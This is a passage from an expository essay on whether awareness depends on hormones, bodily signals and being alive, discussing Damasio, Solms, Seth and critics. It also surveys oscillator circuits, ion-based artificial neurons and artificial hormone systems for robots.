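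Experiments on healthy people are difficult because researchers cannot safely alter many of these signals. Quigley and colleagues add that many studies fail to separate real changes in the body from what participants believe is happening in it. Someone who expects a racing heart may feel anxious even if their heart rate stays the same.

Too much cortisol can change a person's mood. People with Cushing's syndrome, who have an excess of it, often become depressed, and high doses of drugs similar to cortisol can cause elation or even psychosis. *The HPA Axis as Target for Depression* identifies four points in the cortisol loop where antidepressant drugs might act, though trials would need to show that they help.

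Cortisol may affect perception as well. In the 1960s Robert Henkin and his colleagues reported that people with failing adrenal glands could taste much weaker solutions than healthy people could. Treatment with a cortisol-like steroid brought their sensitivity back to normal.

Progesterone seems to influence mood partly through allopregnanolone. *Preclinical and clinical pharmacology of brexanolone (allopregnanolone) for postpartum depression* reports that in animals, the more allopregnanolone rose after a dose of progesterone, the more the progesterone reduced anxiety. Allopregnanolone falls sharply after childbirth, and restoring it can relieve depression. But *Brain Metabolism of Allopregnanolone and Isoallopregnanolone in Male Rat Brain* describes a steroid that opposes allopregnanolone and that researchers have tested as a treatment for severe premenstrual mood symptoms. If both treatments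 work, allopregnanolone can improve or worsen mood depending on the person's brain.

### Signals from the heart, lungs and stomach

Nerves carry some signals from the body much faster than blood can. Each heartbeat stretches the large arteries, and pressure sensors in their walls respond. Averaging the EEG over many heartbeats reveals a small response in the brain about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds after the main electrical peak of each beat (Camara, Filippetti and Sel, *Neurophysiological dynamics of visceral signals in emotion, self and bodily consciousness*). That is fast enough to influence what a person perceives from one moment to the next.

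*I sync, therefore I am* (Young, Ericson and Schooler, 2026) reviews experiments in which people responded more weakly to touches, sounds and pictures while the heart was contracting than while it was relaxing. Emotional pictures often had the opposite effect: they seemed more intense and reached awareness sooner during a contraction. One possible explanation is that the burst of pressure signals from each contraction competes with ordinary sensory input but adds to emotionally important input.

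Heartbeats can affect how much people identify with another person's face. Camara and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants saw their own face blended with a stranger's. When the picture pulsed in time with their heart, participants identified more with the stranger, and their brain's response to the heartbeat changed.

Breathing and digestion have slower rhythms. People detect faint stimuli better at some points in a breath than at others. The stomach has a rhythm of about one cycle every 20 seconds, which continues even when the stomach is disconnected from the brain and spinal cord. Alpha waves at the back of the brain grow stronger and weaker with this rhythm, apparently because of signals from the stomach. The rhythm is too slow to carry the details of what someone sees, but it could make the visual areas more or less responsive.

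The brain's response to the heartbeat may also help doctors assess unresponsive patients. In a 2021 study by Diego Candia-Rivera and colleagues, cited by Camara and colleagues, this response distinguished conscious from unconscious patients after a coma. EEG segments chosen without regard to the heartbeat also helped to tell the patients apart, but less accurately. Like Massimini's magnetic-pulse test, this one doesn't require the patient to do anything. However, a badly damaged cortex may respond less to all signals, so the result does not show that awareness depends on the heartbeat. The response is also hard to measure because the heart's own electrical field reaches the scalp, and studies have found effects at different times and places.

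### Are these signals part of awareness or only a condition for it?

Hormones and body signals could produce every effect described so far by changing the activity of neurons. On that interpretation, the hormone or signal is a prerequisite for some experiences, but only the neural activity is part of the experience itself. A stronger view is that the chemical or bodily state is also part of the experience. Researchers could start to decide between these views by removing a signal and checking whether awareness remains.

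People whose adrenal glands have failed are aware, and so are people without ovaries or testes and people born unable to make leptin. They may be exhausted, have hot flushes or feel constantly hungry, so these hormones affect what people experience. But none of them seems necessary, at its normal level, for having experiences at all.

Such cases cannot show that awareness would survive without any hormones, because each person has lost only one or a few, often incompletely, and many take replacements. The brain also makes steroids itself. Tateiwa and Evers report that some steroids are more concentrated in rats' brains than in their blood, and that they persist in the nervous system after the adrenal glands, ovaries or testes are removed. Deleting the gene for one enzyme stops all steroid production, but mice without that gene die soon after birth unless they receive steroids. Even if the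 mice lost awareness before dying, that would not make steroids part of awareness, since people also lose awareness without oxygen, and few would call oxygen part of an experience.

Similar evidence about the heartbeat comes from a 2011 case in which surgeons in Texas replaced Craig Lewis's failing heart with two continuous-flow pumps. He had no heartbeat, yet he woke up and talked to people, and he lived for about five weeks. A beating heart is therefore not necessary for awareness, at least in someone who has had one for most of his life. However, Lewis's brain still received signals from his lungs, stomach and muscles.

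Young and colleagues quote a patient, described by William James in the 1890s, who could barely feel his heart or his breathing and said, "I do not feel myself alive." His experience had changed profoundly, but he was aware enough to describe the change. His brain may also have still received signals from his body that he couldn't feel, since the brain processes most information from inside the body without awareness.

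Evidence like this supports the conclusion that disturbing the body's signals changes what people experience, sometimes severely. Young and colleagues use it to argue for a stronger claim, that bodily states are a necessary component of conscious states. Theories that ground awareness in the regulation of a living body need further arguments to establish that necessity.

The nearest thing to a brain without a body may be a hemisphere that surgeons have isolated to stop severe seizures. They cut its connections to the other hemisphere, to deeper brain structures and to the pathways for sensation and movement, but leave it in the skull with its blood supply, so hormones can still reach it. Young and colleagues report that isolated hemispheres show sleep-like slow waves while the patient is awake. Hormones in the blood are evidently not enough to keep the cortex in its normal waking state. The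 operation cuts the hemisphere off from the thalamus, the brain's arousal systems and signals from the body, so it is hard to tell which loss causes the slow waves.

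## Does awareness begin with keeping a body alive?

Hunger, thirst and breathlessness are experiences of how the body is doing. The neuroscientists Antonio Damasio, Mark Solms and Anil Seth think such feelings are the foundation of awareness. In their view, awareness evolved because it helps with homeostasis, which means keeping temperature, blood sugar and other quantities within limits the body can survive. People remain aware without a heartbeat or a particular hormone, so these theories can't depend on any single body signal. Their more general claim is that an aware system has to look after a body, and Seth adds that the system has to be alive.

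### Damasio and the feeling body

Suppose a woman walking on a hot day gets thirsty and sees a café. According to Damasio, her nervous system continuously produces feelings of her body's state, including thirst. It also forms images of her surroundings from where she stands, so the café looks small and far ahead. When the feelings and images combine, the café appears to someone, the thirsty woman. *Homeostatic Feelings and the Emergence of Consciousness* presents these three processes as the source of consciousness in mammals.

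*Sensing, feeling and consciousness* (Damasio and Damasio, 2024) argues that homeostatic feelings were the first conscious events in evolution. Bacteria and plants sense and respond in ways that keep them alive, but the Damasios think they feel nothing because they have no nervous system with which to form images of their own condition. Others disagree, including the psychologist Arthur Reber, who has argued that every living cell is conscious.

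Damasio also thinks the nervous system does not produce feelings on its own. Many nerve fibres have a fatty coating, myelin, which speeds up their signals and mostly seals them off from nearby chemicals. Singer and Damasio (2025) report in *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness* that about 80% of the fibres in the vagus nerve, which connects the brainstem with the heart, lungs and gut, have no myelin. These fibres lie close together, exposed to molecules from the surrounding tissue. A few small parts of the brain are also directly exposed to molecules in the blood. One of them, the area postrema, detects toxins and can trigger vomiting.

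Damasio concludes that body and nerve tissue "co-mingle" in interoception, the sensing of the body's interior. The brain can also change what it senses there, for example by releasing chemicals that reduce the pain of an injury, whereas looking at a café doesn't change it. Lundh (2025), in *Feeling and Knowing. Making Minds Conscious*, takes Damasio to mean that a feeling and the thing felt are not separate. Someone might misjudge how far away the café is, but they couldn't feel tired and then find out that they were wrong.

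The anatomy is well established, and experiments have shown that serotonin and several other chemicals act on the vagus nerve. Singer and Damasio also suggest that its fibres influence one another through their electric fields, but say this still needs confirmation.

It is much less clear why mixing signals in this way should produce a feeling. The fibres that run from the nose to the brain have no myelin either, and they carry information about the outside world. The vagus nerve also carries signals about blood pressure, which people don't normally feel. A review of Joseph LeDoux's book *The Four Realms of Existence: A New Theory of Being Human* notes that he describes similar loops between body and brain without mentioning feelings. People can also feel pain in an amputated foot, so a feeling does not always require interaction with the body part where it seems to be.

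### Solms and the brainstem

Solms starts from the fact that people can perceive and learn things without being aware of them, but an unfelt feeling seems to be a contradiction. He therefore looks for the basis of awareness in the circuits that produce feelings, which he places in the upper brainstem rather than the cortex.

His most striking evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, who are born with most of their cortex missing. Solms (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, quotes the neuroscientist Björn Merker, who spent a week with five such children and their families. The children smiled, laughed and preferred particular toys and tunes, and when they were unhappy they cried and arched their backs. Some had seizures that made them briefly unreachable, and their parents could easily tell when they were responsive again. But damage to a small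 area of the brainstem can put a person in a coma.

In *When does consciousness arise?*, Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull (2026) distinguish two brainstem systems, one that keeps an animal awake and another, the periaqueductal grey, that makes being awake feel good or bad. Animals with damage confined to the periaqueductal grey can stay awake but show no emotion, with what one research team called an "affective blank stare". Both systems develop well before the cortex, so Sal-Sarria and colleagues suggest that a simple form of feeling may begin in the last three months of pregnancy.

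Most neuroscientists interpret the brainstem's role differently. *From the origins to the stream of consciousness and its neural correlates*, for example, attributes arousal to the brainstem and most of what a person experiences to the cortex. This view also explains why brainstem damage causes coma, since the cortex can't sustain experience without arousal. Coma therefore doesn't show that the brainstem itself produces experience.

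Much therefore depends on whether the children are aware. Their behaviour is evidence that they are, and people rely on much the same evidence with babies. But many children with hydranencephaly have some cortex left, and a brain might produce a smile without any feeling. The blank stare is ambiguous too. The periaqueductal grey helps control cries and defensive movements, so damage to it might stop an animal from showing feelings it still has. Solms also points out that patients describe strong emotions when doctors stimulate these deep structures, but those patients have a working cortex, which may contribute to the emotion as well as the description.

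### Why hunger might have to feel like something

Solms does not think homeostasis is enough for awareness. A thermostat keeps a room's temperature steady without feeling anything, and people don't feel their bodies regulating blood pressure. He thinks feelings are useful when an animal has several needs and no automatic response to its situation. A tired, hungry animal can't eat and sleep at once, and which need matters more depends on how long it has gone without food and whether a predator is near. The animal has to compare its needs while keeping them distinct. Solms proposes that it does so by feeling them, with hunger feeling different from tiredness.

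He and Karl Friston have put part of this idea into mathematics. Let e be the difference between what the brain predicts and what the senses register, and let ω, the precision, be how much confidence the brain gives to that difference. The brain changes its actions, its predictions and ω itself so as to reduce

F = ½(ωe² − log ω)

For an error of size e, F is lowest when the precision ω = 1/e². Precision therefore settles at 1/4 if errors stay around 2, and rises to 4 if they shrink to 1/2. Solms identifies feeling with this adjustment of precision and calls consciousness "felt uncertainty". In his account, growing uncertainty about a need feels bad, and things turning out as expected feels good.

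A programmer could write this calculation in a few lines, and few people would think the program felt anything. Solms concedes that an unconscious process could conceivably do the same job. He replies that animals could conceivably move without legs too, but that this is no reason to doubt that they use legs. That is a fair answer about animals, but it doesn't settle whether a machine that did the calculation would have feelings. Because Solms describes the mechanism abstractly, his theory leaves more room for awareness in silicon than Damasio's, in which body chemistry plays a direct part.

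### Seth and Lane

Seth's account is based on predictive processing, the theory that the brain perceives by predicting its sensory signals and correcting its errors. Someone who enters a dark room might see a person by the door. As more light reaches the eyes, the signals no longer fit that prediction, and the brain settles on a better one, a coat on a hook. Seth thinks people experience the prediction itself, which he calls a "controlled hallucination".

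With the body, the brain often has to correct an error by changing the signals instead of the prediction. Suppose it predicts a body temperature of 37°C but receives signals that indicate 36°C. Accepting the lower figure would remove the error, but the person would stay cold. If she shivers or puts on a jumper instead, the signals come to match the prediction, which therefore works as a target. Seth proposes that emotions and moods are predictions of this kind. This could explain why we see objects in space, which helps us find out what is there, while emotions feel good or bad, which helps us control the body's state. He also suggests that beneath all other experiences there may be a formless feeling of being alive.

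The biochemist Nick Lane looks for the origin of feeling in single cells. A bacterium uses energy from its food to maintain a voltage across its membrane, which varies with the cell's condition and surroundings. As Seth explains, Lane regards this voltage as a single measure of how well the cell is doing, and as a physical basis for feeling. In animals, he gives a similar role to mitochondria, the descendants of bacteria that supply cells with energy. He suggests that their electromagnetic fields influence neurons and that anaesthetics work by disrupting these fields. Cells do depend on these voltages, but the step from voltage to feeling is speculation, and it conflicts with Damasio's view that bacteria feel nothing.

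### Seth's argument from control to life

*On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* describes Seth's 2025 article as probably the most developed case for biological naturalism.

1. The brain perceives by predicting its sensory signals.
2. It predicts signals from the body mainly to control the body, and feelings are those predictions.
3. This control keeps the organism alive, and every cell, including every neuron, is also working to keep itself alive.
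4. Cells do this through metabolism, which continually rebuilds their parts and their boundary.
5. Metabolism and prediction both minimise free energy, so they are at bottom the same kind of process.
6. Experience therefore depends on being alive.

There is good evidence that expectations influence what people perceive and that the brain regulates the body in advance. For instance, it prevents fainting by raising blood pressure as a person stands up. But the claim that all perception works by prediction is a hypothesis, and so is the further claim that experiences are the predictions themselves. Seth notes that predictive processing can also be just a useful way to model what people perceive.

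The claims about cells are mostly textbook biology. A cell makes the parts it consists of, whereas a car factory makes cars. Biologists call this autopoiesis, or self-production. But Seth also wants to show that a neuron's signals cannot be separated from its upkeep. He cites a 2023 study by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels, whose models suggest that neurons fire some of their spikes to keep harmful metabolic by-products from building up. If so, upkeep affects signalling, but that doesn't show that the two are inseparable. A phone also slows its processor when it gets too hot, and that doesn't make cooling part of the phone's calculations.

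The link between metabolism and prediction is more conjectural. Free energy in physics is energy available to do work, but in Friston's free energy principle it is a statistical quantity that is never smaller than the "surprise" of a sensory signal. Surprise is −log p, where p is the signal's probability under the organism's model. A signal with a probability of 1/2 has a surprise of about 0.7, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 has a surprise of about 6.9. An organism that keeps its average surprise low stays within a narrow range of conditions, which for a fish includes being in water.

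Seth suggests that the two kinds of free energy are, in some physical sense, the same thing. He bases this partly on the physicist Rolf Landauer's result that erasing one bit of information uses at least kT log 2 of energy, where k is a physical constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. But Landauer's minimum applies to computer chips as well as to cells, so it connects information with energy but doesn't show that life is special. Seth acknowledges that researchers still disagree about what the equivalence means.

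Even if human feelings grew out of self-maintenance, it would not follow that every possible experience must. Seth separates a weaker claim, that we can understand human consciousness only in light of our being alive, from the stronger claim that consciousness depends on living material. He leans towards the stronger claim, but says that the weaker is easier to defend and that his case "may well be wrong". He adds, correctly, that every system known to be conscious is alive. But every chess player was also alive until the twentieth century, and chess turned out not to require life. Seth would answer that playing chess is something a system does, while having an experience is not. His observation therefore supports his view only for someone who already accepts that difference.

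### Does experience need something at stake?

Aru, Larkum and Shine also argued in 2023 that living things have "skin in the game". An animal that fails to keep warm dies, so warmth matters to the animal itself, whereas nothing bad happens to a thermostat that fails to keep a house warm. Perhaps only a system with something to lose can have states that are good or bad for it, and so have feelings.

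In Damasio's and Seth's theories, having something at stake is not enough for awareness. A tomato plant can die of cold, but Damasio does not think it feels anything.

The argument that awareness requires keeping a body alive depends on two meanings of "good": what helps a creature survive and what feels good to it. These can differ, since sugar tastes good even to someone whose health it is damaging. To show that only a mortal creature can have feelings, one would have to explain why nothing can feel good to a creature unless some things help it survive. *From hidden springs to endless oceans* quotes Axel Cleeremans and Catherine Tallon-Baudry, who argue that creatures prefer some states to others because they experience things and care about those experiences. If they are right, things matter to a creature because it has experiences, which is nearly the reverse of the argument from survival.

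Many experiences, such as looking at a grey wall, also seem to have no bearing on survival. Seth could reply that the feeling of being alive remains in the background, but the idea of such a feeling is one of the more speculative parts of his theory.

### Objections from Seth's commentators

Kleiner doubts that the properties Seth cites are unique to living things. Engineers already use predictive processing and the free energy principle to design AI systems, and they build robots with bodies. They are also developing hardware in which what a machine has learned cannot be separated from the device that learned it. Kleiner thinks that if biological naturalists say which property matters, engineers may soon build it, and that if they keep switching to whichever property machines still lack, they are choosing it only because machines lack it.

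Seth could accept the first option, since he allows that a machine might be conscious if it were alive in some relevant sense. His view would then make a prediction about which machines could be aware, as a scientific theory should. Self-production seems harder to build than the other properties on Kleiner's list, because a robot that recharges itself still doesn't make its own parts.

Kleiner proposes a different approach that avoids having to define life. He defines biological naturalism as the claim that no formal description, of any mathematical kind, captures what all conscious organisms have in common. If building a machine requires such a description, no machine's design could make it conscious. But the claim doesn't explain what makes organisms conscious, and nobody could confirm it without ruling out every possible formal description.

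In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction* (2025), Godfrey-Smith shares Seth's biological naturalism but rejects his emphasis on prediction. He gives the example of a male funnel-web spider, which spends most of its life ambushing prey from its den. The den is safe and predictable, but the spider has to leave it to mate, so a spider that always avoided surprises would have no offspring. Seth had answered an earlier version of this objection by saying that organisms must let some things change to keep others the same. Godfrey-Smith replies that a spider in its den is already keeping itself the same, and that reproduction has a different purpose.

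A defender of the free energy principle could say that evolution has built the spider to expect to mate, so staying at home would eventually surprise it. But then "expect" means little more than "aim for". Godfrey-Smith's other example, corals, is harder to answer this way. Corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea, and to succeed they must do so at the same time as other corals. A coral never receives any signal of whether it succeeded, so good timing cannot make its future sensations more predictable. These examples weaken the claim that prediction connects experience with metabolism, though metabolism could still matter for some other reason.

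In *Diverse Intelligence*, the biologist Michael Levin and others object that researchers are unlikely to find convincing limits on what can support consciousness. They point to hybrids of evolved and engineered material, and to very simple systems with unexpected abilities. Levin's group has made "xenobots" from frog cells and "anthrobots" from human windpipe cells, which organise themselves and move around in ways these cells normally never do. Seth cites this work as a sign of how much living material can do that a computer's parts can't, while Levin sees the variety of such systems as a reason not to restrict consciousness to living things. Neither conclusion follows easily, because nobody has shown that xenobots or anthrobots experience anything.

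### Human awareness or awareness in general?

A functionalist can accept nearly everything that Damasio, Solms and Seth say about people, including that human awareness may have begun with feelings about the body and may still depend on them. They can still object that these may only be facts about how evolution produced awareness in animals. The human larynx evolved to keep food out of the lungs, and people need it to speak normally, but a loudspeaker can produce speech without one. If regulating a body matters to awareness because of the function it performs, a robot that had to manage its own energy and temperature might meet the requirement without being alive.

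Some experiments could show which parts of life matter for awareness from moment to moment. Cutting off the brain's blood supply removes awareness within about ten seconds, but it disrupts both metabolism and the neural signalling that metabolism powers, so it doesn't show which loss ends awareness. Blocking self-production is more informative. Since the 1960s, memory researchers have given mice drugs that stop most protein production in the brain for several hours. The mice can still learn tasks, although they later forget them. If they are aware while they learn, awareness does not require the brain to keep rebuilding its proteins at the normal rate. It might still require other parts of metabolism, which the drugs don't stop.

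Seth suggests testing whether the brain's large-scale activity can be predicted without knowing the finer details, just as programmers can predict what their software will do without knowing the voltage of each transistor. If researchers could predict patterns of spikes equally well without data on the cells' metabolism, that would suggest the patterns could occur in another material. If the metabolic data improved the predictions, a copy of the brain would probably need something that played the same part as metabolism. Either result would be about the brain's activity, so a biological naturalist could still hold that experience depends on what the brain is.

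Brain organoids, small clumps of human brain tissue grown in a laboratory, could help test whether awareness depends on life itself or on regulating a body. They have metabolism but usually no body to regulate, while a robot could regulate a body without metabolism. If an organoid were aware and the robot were not, that would favour life itself, and the reverse would favour regulation. But researchers do not yet have a sign of awareness that they could trust in both.

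## Can hardware be given brain-like rhythms and hormone loops?

Engineers have built electronic oscillators for more than a century, and one that runs at 40 Hz needs only a few components. Brain rhythms are harder to copy because groups of neurons synchronize one another, and because the rhythm and the neurons' spikes affect each other. Hormone loops raise a different problem because a hormone spreads through a body and changes the cells it reaches, and most machines have no equivalent process.

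### Two rhythms falling into step

Suppose one group of neurons oscillates at 40 Hz and a neighbouring group at 42 Hz. If neither affects the other, the faster group gains two full cycles every second. Connections between the groups can prevent this by slowing the faster one and speeding up the slower one. The simplest equation for this is

dφ/dt = Δω − K sin φ

where φ is the phase difference, meaning how far the faster group is ahead, measured as an angle. A full cycle is 360 degrees, or 2π radians. The left side, dφ/dt, is the rate at which the gap changes. Δω is the difference between the groups' natural frequencies in radians per second, and K is the strength of the coupling between them.

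The frequencies differ by 2 cycles per second, so Δω is 2 × 2π, or about 12.6 radians per second. This difference widens the gap φ, while K sin φ narrows it. Since sin φ can't exceed 1, the two can balance only if K is at least 12.6. With K = 20, they balance when sin φ = 12.6/20, which makes φ about 39 degrees. If the groups affect each other equally, both now run at 41 Hz, with the naturally faster group about 2.6 milliseconds ahead. If a small disturbance widens the gap, K sin φ increases and brings the groups back to 39 degrees.

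With K = 10, the groups never lock, but the faster one takes 0.83 seconds instead of 0.5 to gain a cycle on the slower one. Larger differences in frequency need stronger coupling, so neurons responding to the bright and shaded halves of a cup at 50 Hz and 40 Hz would need a K of at least 63 to lock.

In 1946 the engineer Robert Adler published an equation of this form for radio circuits, and the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto later used a similar one to describe whole populations of oscillators. *Binding threshold units with artificial oscillatory neurons* (2025) cites a proof by Eugene Izhikevich that, under certain conditions, Kuramoto's equation also describes neurons that fire regularly and affect one another through brief pulses. But real gamma rhythms mostly come in short bursts, which the equation leaves out because it assumes that every oscillator keeps oscillating at a constant strength.

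### Programs that calculate a rhythm

A program can solve the equation by updating φ once every simulated millisecond. With K = 20, φ climbs from zero to 0.68 radians (39 degrees) and hardly changes after about a quarter of a simulated second. Nothing in the computer is made to oscillate 41 times a second, and in this version no stored number does either, because the program tracks only the gap between the two rhythms.

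Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, built a neural network from oscillators that follow a more general version of the Kuramoto equation. Each artificial neuron is an arrow. At every step it turns at its own rate, while other arrows pull it towards their direction or push it away. The network learns how strong each pull should be. When it processes a picture, arrows that represent parts of the same object tend to line up, much as von der Malsburg proposed for neurons.

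On one set of computer-generated scenes, the network scored 88.5 for separating objects, where 100 is perfect. Slot Attention, an earlier method, scored 62.4, and the best method in the comparison scored 92.9. The oscillators could also solve Sudoku puzzles. So something like synchrony can help a machine group features, whether or not the brain uses it for that.

However, these oscillators have no frequency in hertz, because the network learns the size of its own steps and a step doesn't correspond to a fixed fraction of a second. A faster computer would finish the steps sooner and give the same answer. If awareness needs a rhythm in real time, this network doesn't have one.

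### Circuits that physically oscillate

A ring oscillator is a loop with an odd number of electronic switches, each of which sets the next to the opposite state. Because the number is odd, the loop can never settle, and its voltages keep rising and falling. *VO2 oscillator circuits optimized for ultrafast, 100 MHz-range operation* (2025) credits John von Neumann with the idea of computing with coupled oscillators. An engineer sets the couplings to represent a problem, and the pattern in which the oscillators synchronise gives the answer.

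Some newer oscillators use vanadium dioxide, which conducts poorly at room temperature but like a metal above about 68°C. Bersano, Masserey and colleagues (2026), in *Monolithically Integrated VO2 Mott Oscillators for Energy-Efficient Spiking Neurons*, put a thin strip of it on a chip, on top of the transistors that supply its current. The current charges a capacitor connected to the strip. At about 0.53 volts the strip suddenly becomes metallic, and the capacitor discharges through it. At about 0.23 volts the strip becomes an insulator again, and the cycle restarts. The circuit can do this 410,000 times a second. The strip uses about 18 trillionths of a joule per pulse.

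Bersano and colleagues also connected two such oscillators through a transistor. They chose a badly matched pair and gave each a different supply voltage to compensate. Both oscillators then averaged 43,000 cycles a second, differing by only 0.017% over a 5-millisecond recording, or roughly 200 cycles. Here two real voltages synchronized each other, whereas the program in the earlier example only calculates that process.

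This is about a thousand times faster than a gamma rhythm, but the speed is easy to change. In Bersano and colleagues' equation, cycle length is proportional to capacitance, so a capacitor about a thousand times larger should slow the circuit to around 40 Hz. Engineers have little reason to do this, since a faster oscillator usually computes faster.

Noise is a more serious obstacle to building large networks. The paired oscillators' cycles matched in average length, but individual cycles varied a lot. *Phase noise analysis and control of VO2-based relaxation type oscillators* (2026) explains that small changes in temperature shift the material's switching point, and that the resulting timing errors can change which oscillators in a network synchronise. Neurons are noisy too, but researchers do not yet know how well large networks of these devices would stay in step.

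The word "neuromorphic" covers both circuits like these and chips that calculate a neuron's behaviour. According to *Microfluidic Neurons, a New Way in Neuromorphic Engineering?*, Carver Mead coined it in the late 1980s, and it describes analogue circuits that use the physics of silicon to reproduce the biophysics of neurons. Heidelberg University's BrainScaleS chips still work roughly this way, with real voltages that rise and fall like membrane voltages, but about a thousand times faster. Intel's Loihi chips are digital, storing each neuron's voltage as a number and sending its spikes as messages. Someone who thinks awareness requires a physical rhythm would therefore have to look at how a particular neuromorphic chip works.

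### Artificial neurons that use ions

In the vanadium dioxide circuit, electrons carry the current. Some recent artificial neurons also use moving ions, as living ones do. Most contain a memristor, a component whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it.

USC Viterbi's *Artificial neurons developed by USC team replicate biological function* (2025) describes a neuron in which silver ions move through a thin layer of oxide. A voltage draws the silver into a filament that conducts electricity, and the filament dissolves when the voltage falls. *Ion-Based Memristive Devices Unlock Compact and Energy-Efficient Neuromorphic Computing* reports that this device needs only one memristor, one transistor and one resistor to imitate six features of neurons, including adding up inputs over time, firing at a threshold and pausing after each spike. Joshua Yang, who led the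 work, acknowledges that neurons do not use silver, but says the physics of ion motion is very similar. Silver is hard to use in ordinary chip factories, so he expects to need a different ion.

Such devices can fire much like real neurons. *Artificial transneurons emulate neuronal activity in different areas of brain cortex* compared a silver-based neuron with recordings from three areas of the cortex in awake macaques. By changing the voltage, the temperature or parts of the circuit, the researchers made one device imitate the irregular spiking in each area.

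A neuron's spike is about 0.1 volts, but typical memristors used to need 0.2 to 2 volts to switch. In *Bioinspired bio-voltage memristors*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2020) lowered this to between 0.04 and 0.1 volts with protein nanowires from a bacterium, and made artificial neurons whose spikes lasted about a millisecond. UMass Amherst reports that a later artificial neuron from the same laboratory also runs at 0.1 volts, and that earlier artificial neurons used ten times the voltage and a hundred times the power.

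Artificial neurons no longer clearly differ from living ones in speed either. Mark Hersam, whose group at Northwestern University prints neurons from flakes of molybdenum disulfide, says that earlier organic devices spiked too slowly and metal-oxide ones too fast. Northwestern Engineering's *Printed Neurons Communicate with Living Brain Cells* (2026) reports that the printed neurons' spikes matched those of living neurons in timing and duration. When researchers applied these signals to slices of mouse cerebellum, the cells responded. Timothée Levi, an expert who did not take part, says in Live Science's *Scientists invent artificial neurons that 'talk' to real brain cells* that engineers can control living neurons this way briefly but not yet for long periods.

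The experiment on mouse tissue shows that an artificial spike can do some of what a real spike does. It is weaker evidence about rhythms, because a cell can respond to a well-timed pulse from almost any source.

### Does the rhythm have to belong to the machine?

Godfrey-Smith thinks a computer can come much closer to reproducing the brain's spikes than its rhythms. A chip can have a physical counterpart to one neuron making another fire, because one part of the chip can switch another. A large-scale rhythm is more diffuse, because it involves ions moving back and forth across billions of membranes and interacting with the cells' firing. A program can represent that movement, but he does not count this as having the rhythm "as part of the machine itself".

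He describes hardware that might qualify. The sizes and shapes of its parts would affect how it kept up its rhythms, and the units of its network would contain something like cell membranes. The hardware would not have to be fully alive. As of March 2026, he knew of none like this.

The condition about size and shape is easy to meet if it means only that geometry affects the rhythm, as a pendulum's length affects its swing. A more interesting example is the artificial neuron in *An ion-electronic hybrid artificial neuron with a widely tunable frequency* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which connects a memristor to a drop of liquid containing iron ions. In tests, it stopped firing if the electrode touched less than 0.22 or more than 1.42 square millimetres of the liquid.

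Li and colleagues' device also has a part that works somewhat like a membrane. When the memristor switches on, ions gather at the electrode's surface and store charge there. This reduces the voltage across the memristor until it switches off, and the device can't fire again easily until the charge has drained away. A change of only 0.2 volts in the input can shift its firing rate from one spike every 17 seconds to 2,860 spikes a second, a range that covers nearly all biological neurons. When the researchers connected it to a cockroach's motor nerves, it made the muscles move differently depending on how fast it fired. But it needed inputs of about 1.2 volts, and electrons cross the electrode's surface where ions would cross a real membrane.

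Other devices come closer in different ways. *Organic Electrochemical Transistors for Neuromorphic Devices and Applications* describes artificial neurons made from a conducting plastic that takes in ions from a surrounding liquid. As in living neurons, their firing rate depends on the type and concentration of ions in the liquid. *Wrinkle-Assisted Nanofluidic Memristors for Geometry-Dependent Ionic Memory* describes devices in which ions move through narrow channels whose shape affects the device's memory. These devices are meant to provide memory, not rhythm.

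None of these devices has everything on Godfrey-Smith's list. Bersano and colleagues' oscillators synchronize but have no ions or membranes. Li and colleagues' neuron has ions but doesn't share a large-scale rhythm with other neurons. Hersam told Live Science that the main problem now is building complete circuits from devices that each mimic one element of the brain.

It is also unclear how much of the list is necessary. Godfrey-Smith thinks the material matters because it affects what the system does. He says biological naturalism does not claim that two systems could do exactly the same things, inside and out, and still differ in whether they are conscious. If he is right, a circuit without ions might be enough, provided its rhythms and spikes affected one another in all the ways that matter. He would need to say which of those interactions depend on membranes, and the experiments on brain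 rhythms have not yet shown that.

### A hormone loop in one equation

Tiw, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Reconfigurable Memristive Spiking Neuron Enabling Advanced Neuromorphic Computing*, imitated the effect of a neuromodulator with a vanadium dioxide neuron that has two control inputs in addition to its ordinary input. Different control voltages make the neuron fire steadily, slow down gradually, fire a short burst or fire once. The control inputs are wires, so they reach only the parts they connect to, whereas a hormone travels throughout the body.

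Let C be the amount of a hormone in the blood. Suppose that a gland makes less of it as C rises, and that the body removes a fixed fraction b of it each hour. Then

dC/dt = s/(1 + C/10) − bC

where s is the rate at which the gland would make the hormone if the blood contained none. The units are illustrative and don't describe a real hormone. If s is 20 times b, C settles at 10. At that level the gland works at half its maximum rate and makes 10b an hour, which is exactly what the body removes.

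If stress doubles s, the level rises to about 15.6 rather than 20, because the extra hormone holds back its own production. Without the feedback, the level would have started at 20 and risen to 40.

In this equation, the level moves smoothly to its new value. A delay like the one in the cortisol loop could make the level pulse, but only if production fell more steeply with rising C than it does here. A spreadsheet could run either version, so the loop's basic pattern is easy to simulate.

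### Robots with artificial hormones

In *Timidity* (2003), Neal and Timmis proposed an artificial endocrine system for controlling robots. They saw emotional responses as useful parts of behaviour that engineers could imitate with mechanisms based on homeostasis. Suppose a robot's sensors detect a nearby wall, and a simulated gland releases a hormone that strengthens the robot's tendency to turn away. If the hormone fades slowly, the robot will keep farther from obstacles for some time afterwards. In *Once More Unto the Breach... Towards Artificial Homeostasis?*, they suggested combining such a system with an artificial neural network and an artificial immune system.

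The hormone in these systems is a number. In the version in *Time series prediction with improved neuro-endocrine model*, it multiplies the strength of a cell's inputs by

C × S × M

where C is the hormone's concentration, S is the cell's sensitivity to it, and M is how well the hormone matches the cell. For a cell with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a perfect match of 1, a concentration of 2 leaves the inputs unchanged and a concentration of 4 doubles them. If several hormones are present, their effects multiply.

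The main benefit of artificial hormones is slower control. In *Endocrine Inspired Modulation of Artificial Neural Networks for Mobile Robotics*, Colin Sauzé and Mark Neal explain that an ordinary network is reasonably good at instant reactions, such as correcting a robot's course, but poor at responding to gradual changes. They apply the idea to sailing robots in *A Biologically Inspired Approach to Long Term Autonomy and Survival*. A hormone that tracked the energy available from the batteries and solar panels could make a robot use its motors less when power was short.

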